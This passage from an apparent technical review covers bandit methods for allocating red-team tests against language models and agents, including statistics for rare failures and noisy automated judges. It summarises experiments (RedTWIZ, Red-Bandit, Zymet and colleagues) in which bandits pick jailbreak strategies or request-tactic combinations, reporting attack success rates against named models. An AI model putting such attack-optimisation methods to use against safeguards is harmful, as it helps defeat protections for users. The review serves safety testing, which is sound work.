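The number of failing inputs seen exactly once in n tests, divided by n, estimates the chance that the next test finds a new failing input. If the family supplies a particular failing input with probability x, the chance that n tests miss it and the next one finds it is x(1 − x)ⁿ. The chance that it turns up exactly once in n tests, divided by n, is x(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same when x is small. Adding these up over all failing inputs shows that the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n.

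The rule that Bubeck and colleagues propose, Good-UCB, tests the family with the highest value of

U/n + C√(ln(4t)/n),

where U is the number of failing inputs seen exactly once, n is the number of tests of that family, t is the number of tests overall and C sets how much the rule explores. The proof of their first bound uses a C of about 4.2. After 100 tests of each arm in the running example, the exploration term would then be 1.36, although no probability can exceed 1, so the tester would spread the tests evenly. In their simulations they used values between 0.02 and 0.5, and found that smaller values seemed to work better when few items were worth finding.

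The bound compares Good-UCB with an oracle that always knows which family has the best chance of a new failure. For 10,000 tests and 100 families, it allows Good-UCB to find 72,000 fewer distinct failures than the oracle, which is uninformative because the shortfall exceeds the number of tests. But the actual shortfall doesn't keep growing as ordinary regret does. Missed failures can still be found, so a tester who chose badly has better opportunities later, and any reasonable rule eventually finds every failure.

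Bubeck and colleagues therefore also measure how many tests a rule needs to bring every family's chance of a new failure below a given level. Suppose each arm in the running example is a family of 10,000 equally likely inputs, so the best arm has 100 failing inputs and each 0.1% arm has ten. The oracle needs about 92,000 tests to bring every family's chance below 0.05%, while equal shares needs about 3 million. Good-UCB matches the oracle's figure in the limit of very large families.

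With only 10,000 tests, this tester should run all of them on the best arm, because that arm's chance of producing a new failure doesn't fall to 0.1% until after about 23,000 tests. The 10,000 tests would yield about 63 different failures. So maximizing the number of failures and maximizing the number of different failures require the same allocation when the best arm has enough variety, but opposite allocations when it contains a single defect.

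The analysis assumes that no failure belongs to two families, which is doubtful in red-teaming, where different approaches often expose the same weakness. When families overlap, even the oracle can choose wrongly. Suppose one family always produces failure A. Two others each produce failure A in 40% of tests, a failure unique to that family in another 40%, and nothing in the rest. With two tests, starting with the first family and then testing one of the others finds 1.4 different failures on average, while testing each of the other two once finds 1.44.

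False flags are a bigger problem. Each usually comes from a new input, so it looks like a failure seen once. In the running example, a large family that never fails would appear to have a 1% chance of producing a new failure, and this estimate would stay near 1% until inputs began to repeat. Someone has to confirm each flag and decide whether two failures are the same.

Software fuzzing involves a similar choice. A fuzzer runs a program on many slightly altered copies of stored inputs, called seeds, and checks for crashes. Seed scheduling is the choice of how many copies to make of each seed. A seed's value depends on what it might still reveal, so a seed that keeps causing the same crash has little value. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each run reaches, and can count reaching a new part as a discovery even if nothing crashes, but a tester who sees only a language model's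 outputs has no such record.

### Naming the arm that fails most often

A safety team may want to know which kind of input is most dangerous so that it can fix that one first. The bandit literature calls this best-arm identification, where the "best" arm is here the most dangerous kind of input. The Poisson method for rare events serves this goal, but it reduces computing time rather than the number of tests.

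Thompson sampling is slow at this. Once an arm has a 95% chance of being the best, it gets 95% of the tests, and only one test in 20 goes to the arms that might still overtake it. Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, proposes a small change called top-two Thompson sampling:

1. Draw one failure rate per arm from the posteriors and note the arm with the highest draw.
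2. With probability β, usually one half, test that arm.
3. Otherwise, keep drawing new sets of rates until a different arm comes out highest, and test that one.

In the earlier example with three arms, ordinary Thompson sampling gives 16% of the next tests to A, 5% to B and 79% to C. Top-two sampling with β at one half gives them 39%, 12% and 49%. However sure the tester becomes about the leader, top-two sampling still gives about half of the tests to the other arms, mostly to those hardest to rule out.

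Russo compared ordinary Thompson sampling with the top-two version on five arms with success rates from 10% to 50%. The two were about equally fast at reaching low levels of confidence in the best arm, but ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more tests to reach 95% confidence and over 250% more to reach 99%. Dividing tests equally among the arms took more than twice as many tests as the top-two rules.

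As the number of tests grows, uncertainty about which arm is best shrinks exponentially under top-two sampling, but only polynomially under ordinary Thompson sampling. With β at one half, the exponent for top-two sampling is at least half the best any rule can achieve. The proof requires a prior that rules out failure rates arbitrarily close to zero, so it doesn't strictly cover arms that never fail.

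The choice of β matters in the running example because the best arm has 99 rivals. To be 95% sure which arm is best, the tester needs odds of roughly 2,000 to 1 that it beats each rival. By a rough calculation, this takes about 158,000 tests if half of them go to the best arm, and about 90,000 if about 7% do. Even the lower figure is nine times the budget of 10,000 tests. If the tester split that budget equally among the arms and named the one with the most failures, breaking ties at random, they would be right about half the time.

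A tester can speed up the search by changing which inputs each arm supplies. *Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea from the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, considers a learner that can explore freely because catastrophes during exploration are only simulated. The learner must then choose one arm that almost never causes a catastrophe. If it draws inputs as they would occur in real use, the number of tests grows with 1/τ, where τ is the tiny tolerable risk of catastrophe.

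Taylor's learner draws inputs from a guess about where catastrophes occur. It then weights each result to correct for how much more often that input appears in testing than in real use. The guess must contain a grain of truth, which means it gives each dangerous input at least 1/a of the probability that input has among all the inputs on which that arm fails. The number of tests then depends on a instead of 1/τ. In the proof it grows with the square of a, which is almost certainly more than necessary according to the discussion below the post.

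A tester can use the same idea to look for dangerous arms. Suppose each input in the running example either always or never fails, and a is 10. Each draw from an arm that contains failing inputs then has at least a 10% chance of producing a failure, however rare failures are in real use. After 29 draws without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the arm contains no failing inputs. Checking all 100 arms would take at most 2,900 tests. The post concedes that it may be very hard to make a guess this good for every arm, including arms that fail in ways nobody expected.

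### Estimating failure rates

An arm's failures divided by its tests is a biased estimate of its failure rate if the results influenced how many tests the arm got. Suppose an arm truly fails in 1% of tests. The tester runs it 100 times, stops if it never fails, and otherwise runs it another 900 times. In 37% of campaigns the arm passes all 100 tests, and the recorded rate is zero. In the rest, the extra 900 tests pull a high early rate back towards 1%, so these campaigns don't offset the zeros, and the recorded rate averages 0.67% over many campaigns.

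Thompson sampling causes the same problem because it favors arms that have already produced failures. An arm with too few failures in its early tests gets few further tests, so its estimated failure rate stays too low, whereas an arm with too many early failures gets more tests, which correct the estimate.

Other ways of reporting the results can exaggerate failure rates. If an arm with a true failure rate of 0.1% fails once in its first 100 tests, and the tester reports it as the most dangerous arm so far, its recorded rate is ten times its true rate. Pooling all the tests exaggerates even more. If half of the tests go to the best arm and the rest are spread evenly, about 0.5% of all tests fail, which is 27 times the average failure rate of the 100 arms.

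Kher and colleagues point out that a posterior remains valid when earlier results determine what to test next. Bayes' rule uses only the results, so the reason for running a test doesn't affect the posterior. But the estimate depends on the prior, especially for an arm with few or no failures.

The simplest fix is to choose the arms and the number of tests per arm in advance, run fresh tests, and calculate the failure rates from those tests alone. For an arm with a 1% failure rate, 1,000 fresh tests give a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points and use a tenth of the budget.

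A tester who knows how likely each test was can also use the results of the adaptive campaign, with the same inverse weighting as in the random audits described earlier. If X is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability with which the rule chose the arm for that test, the estimate is

(1/T) × Σ X/π,

where the sum runs over the tests of that arm and T counts the tests of all arms. At each step, the arm has probability π of being tested and probability θ of failing if it is. The expected contribution is therefore π × θ/π = θ, whatever happened before.

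Thompson sampling doesn't produce these probabilities directly, but the tester can estimate them by drawing from the posteriors many times, without running the system. Every test in a batch uses the same posteriors, so the running example needs only 50 of these calculations. The method doesn't work with greedy or UCB rules, which usually give all but one arm a probability of zero. The method is also as unstable as the audits were. If an arm has a 0.1% chance of selection and its test finds a failure, that one failure adds ten percentage points to the arm's estimated rate.

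To estimate the average failure rate over all arms, the tester needs a different allocation. An arm's contribution to the error depends on how much its results vary, so the best plan gives each arm tests in proportion to the standard deviation of a single result, √(θ(1 − θ)). In the running example, this gives the 2,590 and 820 tests in the table. The true average is 0.019%, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.004 percentage points, down from 0.014 under equal shares. But the tester can't follow this plan without knowing which arms fail.

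Morimoto, Goldin and Ho (2025), in *Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning*, propose an algorithm for a similar problem, where a researcher has plenty of cases but can afford only N labels. It spends half the labels training a classifier that sorts the cases into groups with similar labels. It then divides the remaining labels among the groups, giving more to groups whose labels vary more. The squared error is of order

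(ν + e^(−cN/ln N)) / N,

up to logarithmic factors, where ν is the error of the best available classifier and c is a constant. With a simple random sample, the squared error is the variance of the labels divided by N. The saving is therefore large only if the classifier can predict the labels well.

This is a serious limitation when failures are rare. A classifier that always predicts "no failure" is wrong only when there is a failure, so its error is θ, almost the same as the variance θ(1 − θ). In the running example, even the best arm passes 99% of its tests, so the most accurate classifier predicts "no failure" for every arm. All the arms then fall into one group, and the method has no advantage over random sampling. The paper describes a similar case and suggests penalising missed positives more heavily, so that the classifier separates groups with different rates even when both rates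 are below one half.

Morimoto and colleagues also compared their algorithm with Thompson sampling and simple random sampling on simulated data, using budgets of 10 to 100 labels. About half the labels were positive, and the researchers flipped up to 10% of all labels at random. Their algorithm eventually had the lowest error, while Thompson sampling stopped improving as the budget grew. They attribute Thompson sampling's plateau to the bias in its averages, citing Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019).

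Thompson sampling also had a different goal in this comparison, which was to find the group with the highest rate, so it sampled the other groups less. The proof for the new algorithm treats the group averages as unbiased, although earlier labels affect how many more each group gets. That step looks doubtful because a group with no positives so far appears to have no variation and gets fewer labels, like the arm that the tester stopped testing after 100 tests.

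Bandit methods can estimate better when the reward is information, as when Kher and colleagues count the prompts with a pass rate above a threshold. If γ is the posterior probability that a prompt's pass rate is below the threshold, that prompt adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count. The method next tests the prompt for which one more result is expected to reduce γ(1 − γ) most. The greedy version calculates this expected reduction using each prompt's mean pass rate, while the Thompson version uses a randomly drawn pass rate.

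The simulation ran each rule 1,000 times on 100 prompts with a 95% threshold and compared both versions with round-robin, which cycles through the prompts in order.

| True pass rates | Result |
|---|---|
| All 100 prompts almost always pass | No difference between the rules |
| All 100 almost always fail | No difference |
| 50 almost always pass, 50 pass 75% of the time | Both adaptive rules beat round-robin, and greedy converged faster than Thompson |
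| 95 almost always pass, five pass 93% of the time | Little difference in variance, but only the adaptive rules kept gaining confidence in the right count |

Greedy doesn't get stuck here as it does when the goal is to find the most failures. Repeatedly testing a prompt settles whether it is above the threshold, which makes further tests of it less useful, so greedy moves on without random exploration. On recorded outputs from two agent benchmarks, greedy needed 43–44% fewer runs than round-robin on average.

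A well-defended system looks more like the cases where adaptive choice made no difference. Suppose the tester in the running example wants to count the arms that fail more than 0.5% of the time. Under a flat prior, an arm needs nearly 600 tests without a failure before the chance that its failure rate exceeds 0.5% drops to 5%. That comes to almost 60,000 tests for 100 arms. Until some arm fails, the tester has no reason to favour one over another.

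### Claiming that failures are absent

An arm's chance of passing n tests in a row, (1 − θ)ⁿ, falls to 5% when its failure rate θ is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if an arm has had n tests and no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about

3/n.

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper confidence limit on an arm's failure rate after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*. If Thompson sampling abandons an arm after 40 such tests, the limit is 7.5% (7.2% by the exact formula). The arm could therefore fail several times as often as the best arm in the running example, which has a 67% chance of passing 40 tests in a row. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 tests per arm, or 30,000 for all 100 arms.

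The rule still holds if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop. The limit is wrong only if the arm passes at least its first 3/θ tests, and the chance of that is at most 5% no matter when the tester stops. But the count must include every test of the arm, so the tester can't restart the count after a failure unless a developer has changed the system.

The confidence level applies to one arm at a time. To be 95% confident that the limits for 100 arms all hold at once, the tester must replace 3 with about 7.6. After 100 tests of each arm without a failure, each limit is about 7.6% instead of 3%.

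Pooling the tests supports a much stronger claim about the average. If each arm gets the same number of tests, 10,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound of 0.03% on the average failure rate across the arms. About 15% of campaigns in the running example would find no failures, even though ten of the arms do fail. The bound on the average would be correct, but it would also hold if one arm failed 3% of the time and the other 99 never failed.

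An evaluator that misses failures weakens all these limits. A record without flags limits sθ instead of θ, where s is the sensitivity, so the limit on the failure rate becomes

3/(sn).

| Tests without a failure flagged | Limit if the evaluator catches every failure | Limit at 90% sensitivity | Limit at 20% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 8.3% | 37.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.3% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.1% | 5% |
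| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.5% |

With the 6% sensitivity of the weakest judge in Gao's comparison, 40 tests without a flag give an upper limit of 125% on the arm's failure rate, which rules out nothing. If the tester doesn't know the sensitivity, they can't set a limit. A sensitivity measured on other arms helps only if the evaluator is equally good at spotting failures on this arm.

False flags leave the limit valid, but they add entries to the record that aren't real failures. In the running example, an arm that never fails has a 33% chance of getting at least one false flag in 40 tests. A person can check the flags and remove the false ones. If that person sometimes rejects a real failure, s must be the share of failures that the evaluator flags and the person confirms.

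A low limit per test may still not be reassuring if someone can try many times. An arm that passes 3,000 tests could have a failure rate of 0.1%, and 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one failure 63% of the time. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this kind of risk for a whole set of harmful requests. They make n attempts at each request, fit a Beta(α, β) distribution to the success rates across requests, and predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in N attempts:

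1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The smaller α is, the more requests have success rates close to zero, and the more slowly the total rises with extra attempts. A variant of this formula, starting from the success rate measured at 100 attempts, predicted the rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.)

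The number of attempts can also change which arm looks most dangerous. In one comparison, the attack method that did worse with one attempt per request did better with 15. This can happen when one method succeeds often on a few requests and another succeeds occasionally on many.

But Feng and colleagues' formula can't be used to show that failures are absent, because a Beta distribution gives no probability to a success rate of exactly zero. The predicted share therefore always approaches 100% as N grows. In the running example, where 90 of the 100 arms never fail, the true share would never exceed 10%.

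## Experiments on language models and agents

Four recent experiments used bandit rules to choose which tests to run on language models or agents. In each, the bandit rules produced more recorded failures than equal or random allocation. But failures were common in all four experiments, three relied on automated judges, and the rules could use each result before choosing the next test.

### Failures weighted by impact

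The airline study by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury has the most detailed comparison of allocation rules. It uses 50 scenarios from τ-bench, a public test set for customer-service agents, and 20 that the researchers added. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both the agent and the customer. The 70 scenarios have 824 recorded trials in total, with 6 to 17 per scenario. A trial counts as a failure if the agent's actions and the final state of the bookings don't match a reference solution.

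A wrong answer about baggage allowances matters less than a payment that nobody can reverse. The researchers therefore gave each scenario a fixed impact score, which depends only on the task:

- 5 if the task calls for an irreversible action;
- 4 if the agent must change a booking and the change needs payment or confirmation;
- 3 if the agent must change a booking without either;
- 1 if the agent only looks up information.

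Each failure adds its scenario's impact score to the total, and the tester wants the highest total. The only change to Thompson sampling is that the tester multiplies each scenario's draw by its impact score and tests the scenario with the highest product. A scenario with a score of 5 and a draw of 0.3 (product 1.5) is tested before one with a score of 1 and a draw of 0.9 (product 0.9).

A second version also uses 17 features of each scenario, such as whether it involves a payment or a change of date. After every trial, a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) predicts a failure rate p̂ for all 70 scenarios, including untested ones. The prediction counts as two imaginary trials. After r failures in n trials, the posterior is

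Beta(1 + 2p̂ + r, 1 + 2(1 − p̂) + n − r).

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared the rules by replaying the recorded trials. They shuffled each scenario's trials and gave a rule the next one each time it chose that scenario. They repeated this with the same 30 shuffles for every rule. The table shows each rule's average share of the oracle's total, where the oracle knows every result in advance.

| Rule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
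|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| ε-greedy, ignoring impact | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| ε-greedy, weighted by impact | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling, no features | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, Thompson sampling with features scored 215.4 points on average, compared with 62.2 for equal shares and 250 for the oracle. Thompson sampling found twice as many failures as equal shares (about 44 compared with 22), and their average impact was about 1.7 times as high (nearly 5 compared with 2.9). These failure counts were calculated by multiplying the study's failures per dollar by its costs.

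Nearly all of those 44 failures came from scenarios with the top score. A scenario has about 12 recorded trials on average, so a rule could fill most of a 50-trial budget by repeating four or five scenarios. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

### How much the bandit added

At 50 trials, the impact-weighted ε-greedy rule (ε = 0.1) achieved most of the gain without Thompson sampling. It ranks scenarios by impact multiplied by observed failure rate and treats untested scenarios as if they always fail. It reached 82.1% of the oracle's total, slightly more than Thompson sampling without features.

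The ε-greedy rule that ignored impact found almost as many failures, about 42, but reached only 66.5% because those failures had less impact. The impact scores therefore account for much of the difference between the adaptive rules. The researchers set these scores before any trial, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a wrong score would steer the rules away from scenarios that matter.

With 100 trials, the impact-weighted ε-greedy rule scored 382.1 points and Thompson sampling with features scored 374.7, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.075 after correction for multiple comparisons). Thompson sampling led by 76 points at 300 trials and 46 at 500. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury attribute this to exploration, which tapers off under Thompson sampling but not under ε-greedy. Once a scenario passes its first trial, the ε-greedy rule also retests it only through random exploration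 until the scenarios with recorded failures run out.

Scenario features added 10.9 points with a budget of 50 trials and 9.7 with 100, but made no reliable difference from 150 onwards. The regression helps at first because it provides the only evidence about untested scenarios, and it matters less once each scenario has its own results. Removing the four features that determine the impact score made no significant difference, so the gain didn't come from giving the rule the same information twice.

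The results for budgets of 300 and more also reflect the limited number of trials available for each replayed scenario. Once those trials run out, the rules must move on, even if the scenario failed every time. With a budget of 700, the adaptive rules used 21% to 24% of their trials on scenarios that never failed, because the others had few trials left. On a live system, a rule could keep repeating the same scenario.

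The significance tests are also limited because all 30 replays reshuffle the same 824 trials. They show how much the results depend on trial order, but not whether the ranking would hold for another agent or set of scenarios.

At the 50-trial budget, about 43% of trials fail under equal shares, so the regression quickly has failures to learn from. In the running example, the first true failure takes about 5,300 tests on average under equal shares, and until then the regression would predict a failure rate near zero for every arm. Its two imaginary trials would change the flat prior to roughly Beta(1, 3), whose mean of one quarter is still far above the best arm's 1%.

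Checking against a reference solution avoids the random disagreements of a language-model judge, but the reference can be wrong. A scenario with a wrong reference might fail on every trial, and all the adaptive rules would then give it more trials.

### Bandits that choose attacks

The other three experiments use bandits to choose how to attack a model. In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest in which some teams defended coding assistants and others attacked them. The system's arms are seven attack strategies. In their own trials before the contest, they ran 200 conversations split equally among the strategies, then 200 more in which one of four planners chose the strategy. The table shows the share of the second 200 that their judges flagged.

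| Planner | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 78.0% | 29.0% | 80.0% | 62.3% |
| ε-greedy | 85.0% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 75.7% |
| UCB | 84.0% | 65.5% | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 84.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% | 80.5% |

Adaptive choice helped most against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, where equal shares did worst. Against Llama 3.1 8B, even the weakest strategy succeeded 55% of the time under equal shares, so a planner had little to gain by choosing well. On the Claude model, Thompson sampling led UCB by five points, which is about one standard error for samples of 200 and too small to show that either rule is better.

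Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the contest because it used a wider range of strategies. Against Llama 3.1 8B, Thompson sampling put 121 of 200 conversations into one strategy and none into two others, while UCB used all seven, with between 4 and 57 conversations each. UCB's broad exploration was less useful in a second layer of planning, which chose among ten categories of harmful request. UCB gave the categories almost equal shares and had a success rate of 85%, compared with 84% for exactly equal shares, 86.5% for Thompson sampling and 87.5% for ε-greedy.

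*Red-Bandit* uses a UCB or ε-greedy bandit to choose among ten attack styles, each with its own trained prompt writer. To separate the effects of the ε-greedy bandit and the training, the researchers ran the system with and without each. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, with one attempt per request.

| | Styles chosen at random | Styles chosen by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained prompt writer | 38.5% | 50.9% |
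| Trained prompt writers | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points without training but only three with it. The test set contains 104 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public collection, so the three-point gain amounts to three more successful requests, which is well within chance variation.

The researchers also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose a model's weaknesses, since it should settle on the styles that work best. But for three of the four models tested, the bandit's two allocation rules, UCB and ε-greedy, differed in which style they used most. Against GPT-4o, ε-greedy put 45.8% of its attempts into a style that UCB used for only 7.3%. Shares of attempts depend on the allocation rule and on early luck, so a tester who wants a diagnosis needs success rates from a fixed number of fresh tests per style.

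Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, work with far more arms. Each arm pairs one of 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 tactics, which gives about 670 million combinations. No tester could keep a separate posterior for each, so a small neural network predicts the evaluator's verdict from numerical summaries of the two texts. This form of Thompson sampling works as follows:

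1. Pick 500 combinations at random.
2. For each one, compute the network's predicted score and the uncertainty of that prediction.
3. Draw a score from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
4. Run the combination with the highest draw, then update the network with the verdict.

A combination that succeeds can't be chosen again. One setting controls the width of the distributions. Zymet and colleagues tried a wide, exploratory version and a narrow, aggressive one, each for 10,000 trials, the same number as in the running example. The table gives the share of trials flagged, with the number of different requests among the flagged trials in brackets.

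| Target | Random combinations | Exploratory bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive bandit produced five times as many flags as random choice but covered only 22% more requests. The exploratory bandit produced about a third as many flags as the aggressive one but covered more requests. A tester looking for distinct failures would prefer the exploratory bandit, even though its success rate is much lower.

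These gains come from sharing evidence, since a verdict on one combination changes the predictions for similar texts. The choice of Thompson sampling seems to matter less. In a separate test on Mistral-7B, Thompson sampling reached a success rate of about 78% by the end of the run, and a UCB rule on the same network reached about 75%.

Zymet and colleagues also trained a bandit on one target and used it on another without further learning. The exploratory version trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 18.4% of trials on Llama-3-70B, compared with 8.8% for random choice. The version trained on Llama-3-70B itself succeeded in 15.5%, but that figure includes early trials in which it was still learning. This is some evidence that a tester can learn where to look for failures on a system that fails often and apply that knowledge to one that fails less. However, Llama-3-70B failed far more often than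 the arms in the running example.

### Who checked the verdicts

All three attack experiments depend on automated judges. Horal and colleagues measured the accuracy of theirs, a small language model they trained to detect malicious code, on a tenth of about 1,440 labelled examples. It caught 75.0% of the malicious examples, and 88.2% of the examples it flagged were malicious. Given the mix of malicious and harmless examples, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 14%.

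They had rejected a larger model that caught 98.8% of the malicious cases, because its false positives would have misdirected the planner. The larger model's reported precision implies that it flagged more than 80% of the harmless examples. Even with the stricter judge, only about 5% of the flags would be correct for an arm that fails in 1% of tests, and ruling out one harmless arm would take about 60,000 tests by the ln T / kl formula.

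The same judges guided the planners and scored them. If the judges wrongly flag one strategy's outputs more often than others', a planner that favours that strategy gets a better score as a result. In the contest, people checked outputs and scoring followed the organisers' guidelines. Against one defender, the UCB planner used one strategy for 111 of its 200 attacks and another for 69, though the first succeeded 25% of the time and the second 44%. A UCB rule given those results would have favoured the second strategy. Mistakes by the team's own judges could explain why the planner favoured the first, but so could unusual results in the opening phase.

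The contest doesn't show how much the planner helped, either, because the team added it in the second tournament and also went from four attack strategies to seven. The team's overall success rate rose from 27.8% in the first tournament to 34.9% in the second, then fell to 12.3% in the third, against stronger defenders.

In *Red-Bandit*, the bandit learns from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, while other evaluators measure success. The researchers argue that good scores from these other evaluators are evidence that the system isn't merely exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. Using separate evaluators is better than using one for both purposes, but the AdvBench measure is crude. It counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, even if the reply is useless or irrelevant.

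The paper excludes verdicts from GPT-4o, which it says often missed successful attacks. In its example, the reply to a request about car theft gave generic steps for studying the subject, such as defining the scope and gathering data, and GPT-4o judged it safe. A person might well agree with GPT-4o. The paper reports no systematic human check of how often each evaluator was right.

Zymet and colleagues used Llama-Guard-2, another version of the classifier, to guide the bandit and to score the 10,000 trials. They acknowledge that it may have made errors in both directions, and they report no human check. The aggressive bandit's successes against Llama-3-70B were more concentrated in medical and health topics than the exploratory bandit's. Llama-3-70B may be weaker on those topics, or the classifier may flag harmless medical answers more often.

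They also ran the system on 400 requests from HarmBench, using a different classifier to judge success. The bandit could make up to 150 attempts per request, and one flag was enough. It succeeded on every request against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. As with the Best-of-N attack, false flags add up over so many attempts. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, 150 harmless replies would produce at least one flag 78% of the time. (The HarmBench classifier is also one of the judges that often did little better than guessing in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, on outputs that were hard to judge.)

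### Rare failures, noisy verdicts and batches

The next table compares the experiments on the three conditions that make the running example hard. The second column gives the share of tests that counted as failures under equal or random choice.

| Experiment | Failures under equal or random choice | Evaluator the rule learned from | Human check of verdicts | When the rule used results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
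| Maji and Ghose Chowdhury | 42–43% | Reference solution | None reported | After each trial |
| Horal and colleagues | 29–80% | Their own judges | In the contest, not in the comparison of planners | After an opening phase of 200 |
| *Red-Bandit* | 39–56% | Llama Guard | No systematic check | After each attempt |
| Zymet and colleagues | 9–25% | Llama-Guard-2 | None reported | After each trial |

None of these experiments tests rare failures. The lowest rate, 8.8%, is more than 400 times the running example's average failure rate of 0.019%. At 8.8%, random choice gets its first flag after about 11 trials, so even a rule that needs many successes to learn will get enough within a few hundred trials.

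The three attack experiments have noisy verdicts, but none measures how the noise affects the allocation. That would require knowing which outputs were true failures and comparing a rule that learns from flags with one that learns from the true outcomes. A tester could adapt the airline study to do this by adding artificial errors to its recorded results and replaying the same rules.

Batches have been studied the least. Horal and colleagues use an opening phase that resembles a single large batch, because the planner ignores all results until the phase ends. Each strategy gets 28 or 29 conversations, enough to show large differences when most attacks succeed. The first batch of the running example gives each of 100 arms two tests on average, which shows almost nothing.

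A brief search in October 2026 found no newer study that combines low failure rates, a fallible evaluator and batches, though one may exist. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* has a similar purpose. Its scheduler uses the outcomes of earlier requests to decide which attacks to try first on later ones, and its costs include the scheduler's overhead as well as the attacks. Khandelwal's panel of judges addresses evaluator mistakes, but failures weren't rare in that study.

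Work on software fuzzing is older than the experiments on language models and closer to the case where failures are rare. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury call it one of the strongest precedents for their approach, and note that Woo and colleagues treated choosing seeds as a bandit problem in 2013. However, a crash is much easier to recognise than a harmful answer, so fuzzing results provide little evidence about what happens when evaluators make mistakes.

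### A simulation that would fill the gap

The running example is simple enough to simulate without calling a language model. The simulation can generate each test's true result from the arm's failure rate, then the evaluator's verdict from the evaluator's error rates. It should vary the three conditions separately so that any loss can be traced to its cause.

| Condition | Easier setting | Running example |
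|---|---|---|
| Failure rates of the ten failing arms | 40% for the best, 4% for the other nine | 1% for the best, 0.1% for the other nine |
| Evaluator | Makes no mistakes | 1% false-positive rate, 90% sensitivity |
| Timing | One test at a time | 50 batches of 200 |

Combining these settings gives eight versions of the problem, which would show whether the conditions make each other worse. For instance, a false flag might waste more tests when they run in batches, because the tester can commit many of them to a harmless arm before seeing another result.

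The experiments should compare equal shares, ε-greedy, Thompson sampling with a flat prior, and Thompson sampling with the Beta(0.03, 180) prior, using the correct posterior for flags. Another version of Thompson sampling should estimate its prior during the campaign. Each rule should also run once with a second evaluator checking every flag. Further runs could give each arm its own false-positive rate, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, to see how often the rules settle on a harmless arm.

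ε-greedy belongs in the comparison because it could do surprisingly well when the evaluator is perfect. Suppose it breaks ties at random and makes 10% of its choices at random. Before the first failure, it spreads its tests roughly equally. Afterwards, it puts about 90% of them on the arm that failed, which is the best arm slightly more than half the time. A rough calculation gives about 30 true failures on average when the tester sees each result before the next test, compared with two or three for Thompson sampling with a flat prior. With the running example's evaluator, the first flag arrives after only about 100 tests, and it comes from the best arm only about 2% of the time. The simulation would show how much of the advantage survives.

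The main measure should be the number of true failures each rule finds, whether or not the evaluator flags them. The simulation should also record how many true failures are flagged, how many failing arms are found and what share of tests is run on harmless arms. Two results are known in advance and can be used to check the code. In the hardest version, equal shares should find 1.9 true failures and produce about 100 false flags on average. Always testing the best arm should find 100 true failures.

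Thirty repetitions, as in the airline study, would be too few here. A rule that searches until it finds the best arm and then stays there finds no failures in some campaigns and dozens in others. The well-informed tester described earlier averages about 38 failures per campaign, with a standard deviation of about 36. The average of 30 campaigns would therefore have a standard error of more than six failures, while 10,000 campaigns would reduce it to about 0.4. Comparisons between rules would be more precise still if every rule got the same result on its nth test of a given arm, as in the airline replays.

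Replaying real outputs would be more realistic but much more expensive. A rule might put nearly the whole budget on any one of the 100 arms, so each arm would need up to 10,000 recorded tests, or a million in total. People would also have to label enough of the outputs to establish which were true failures.
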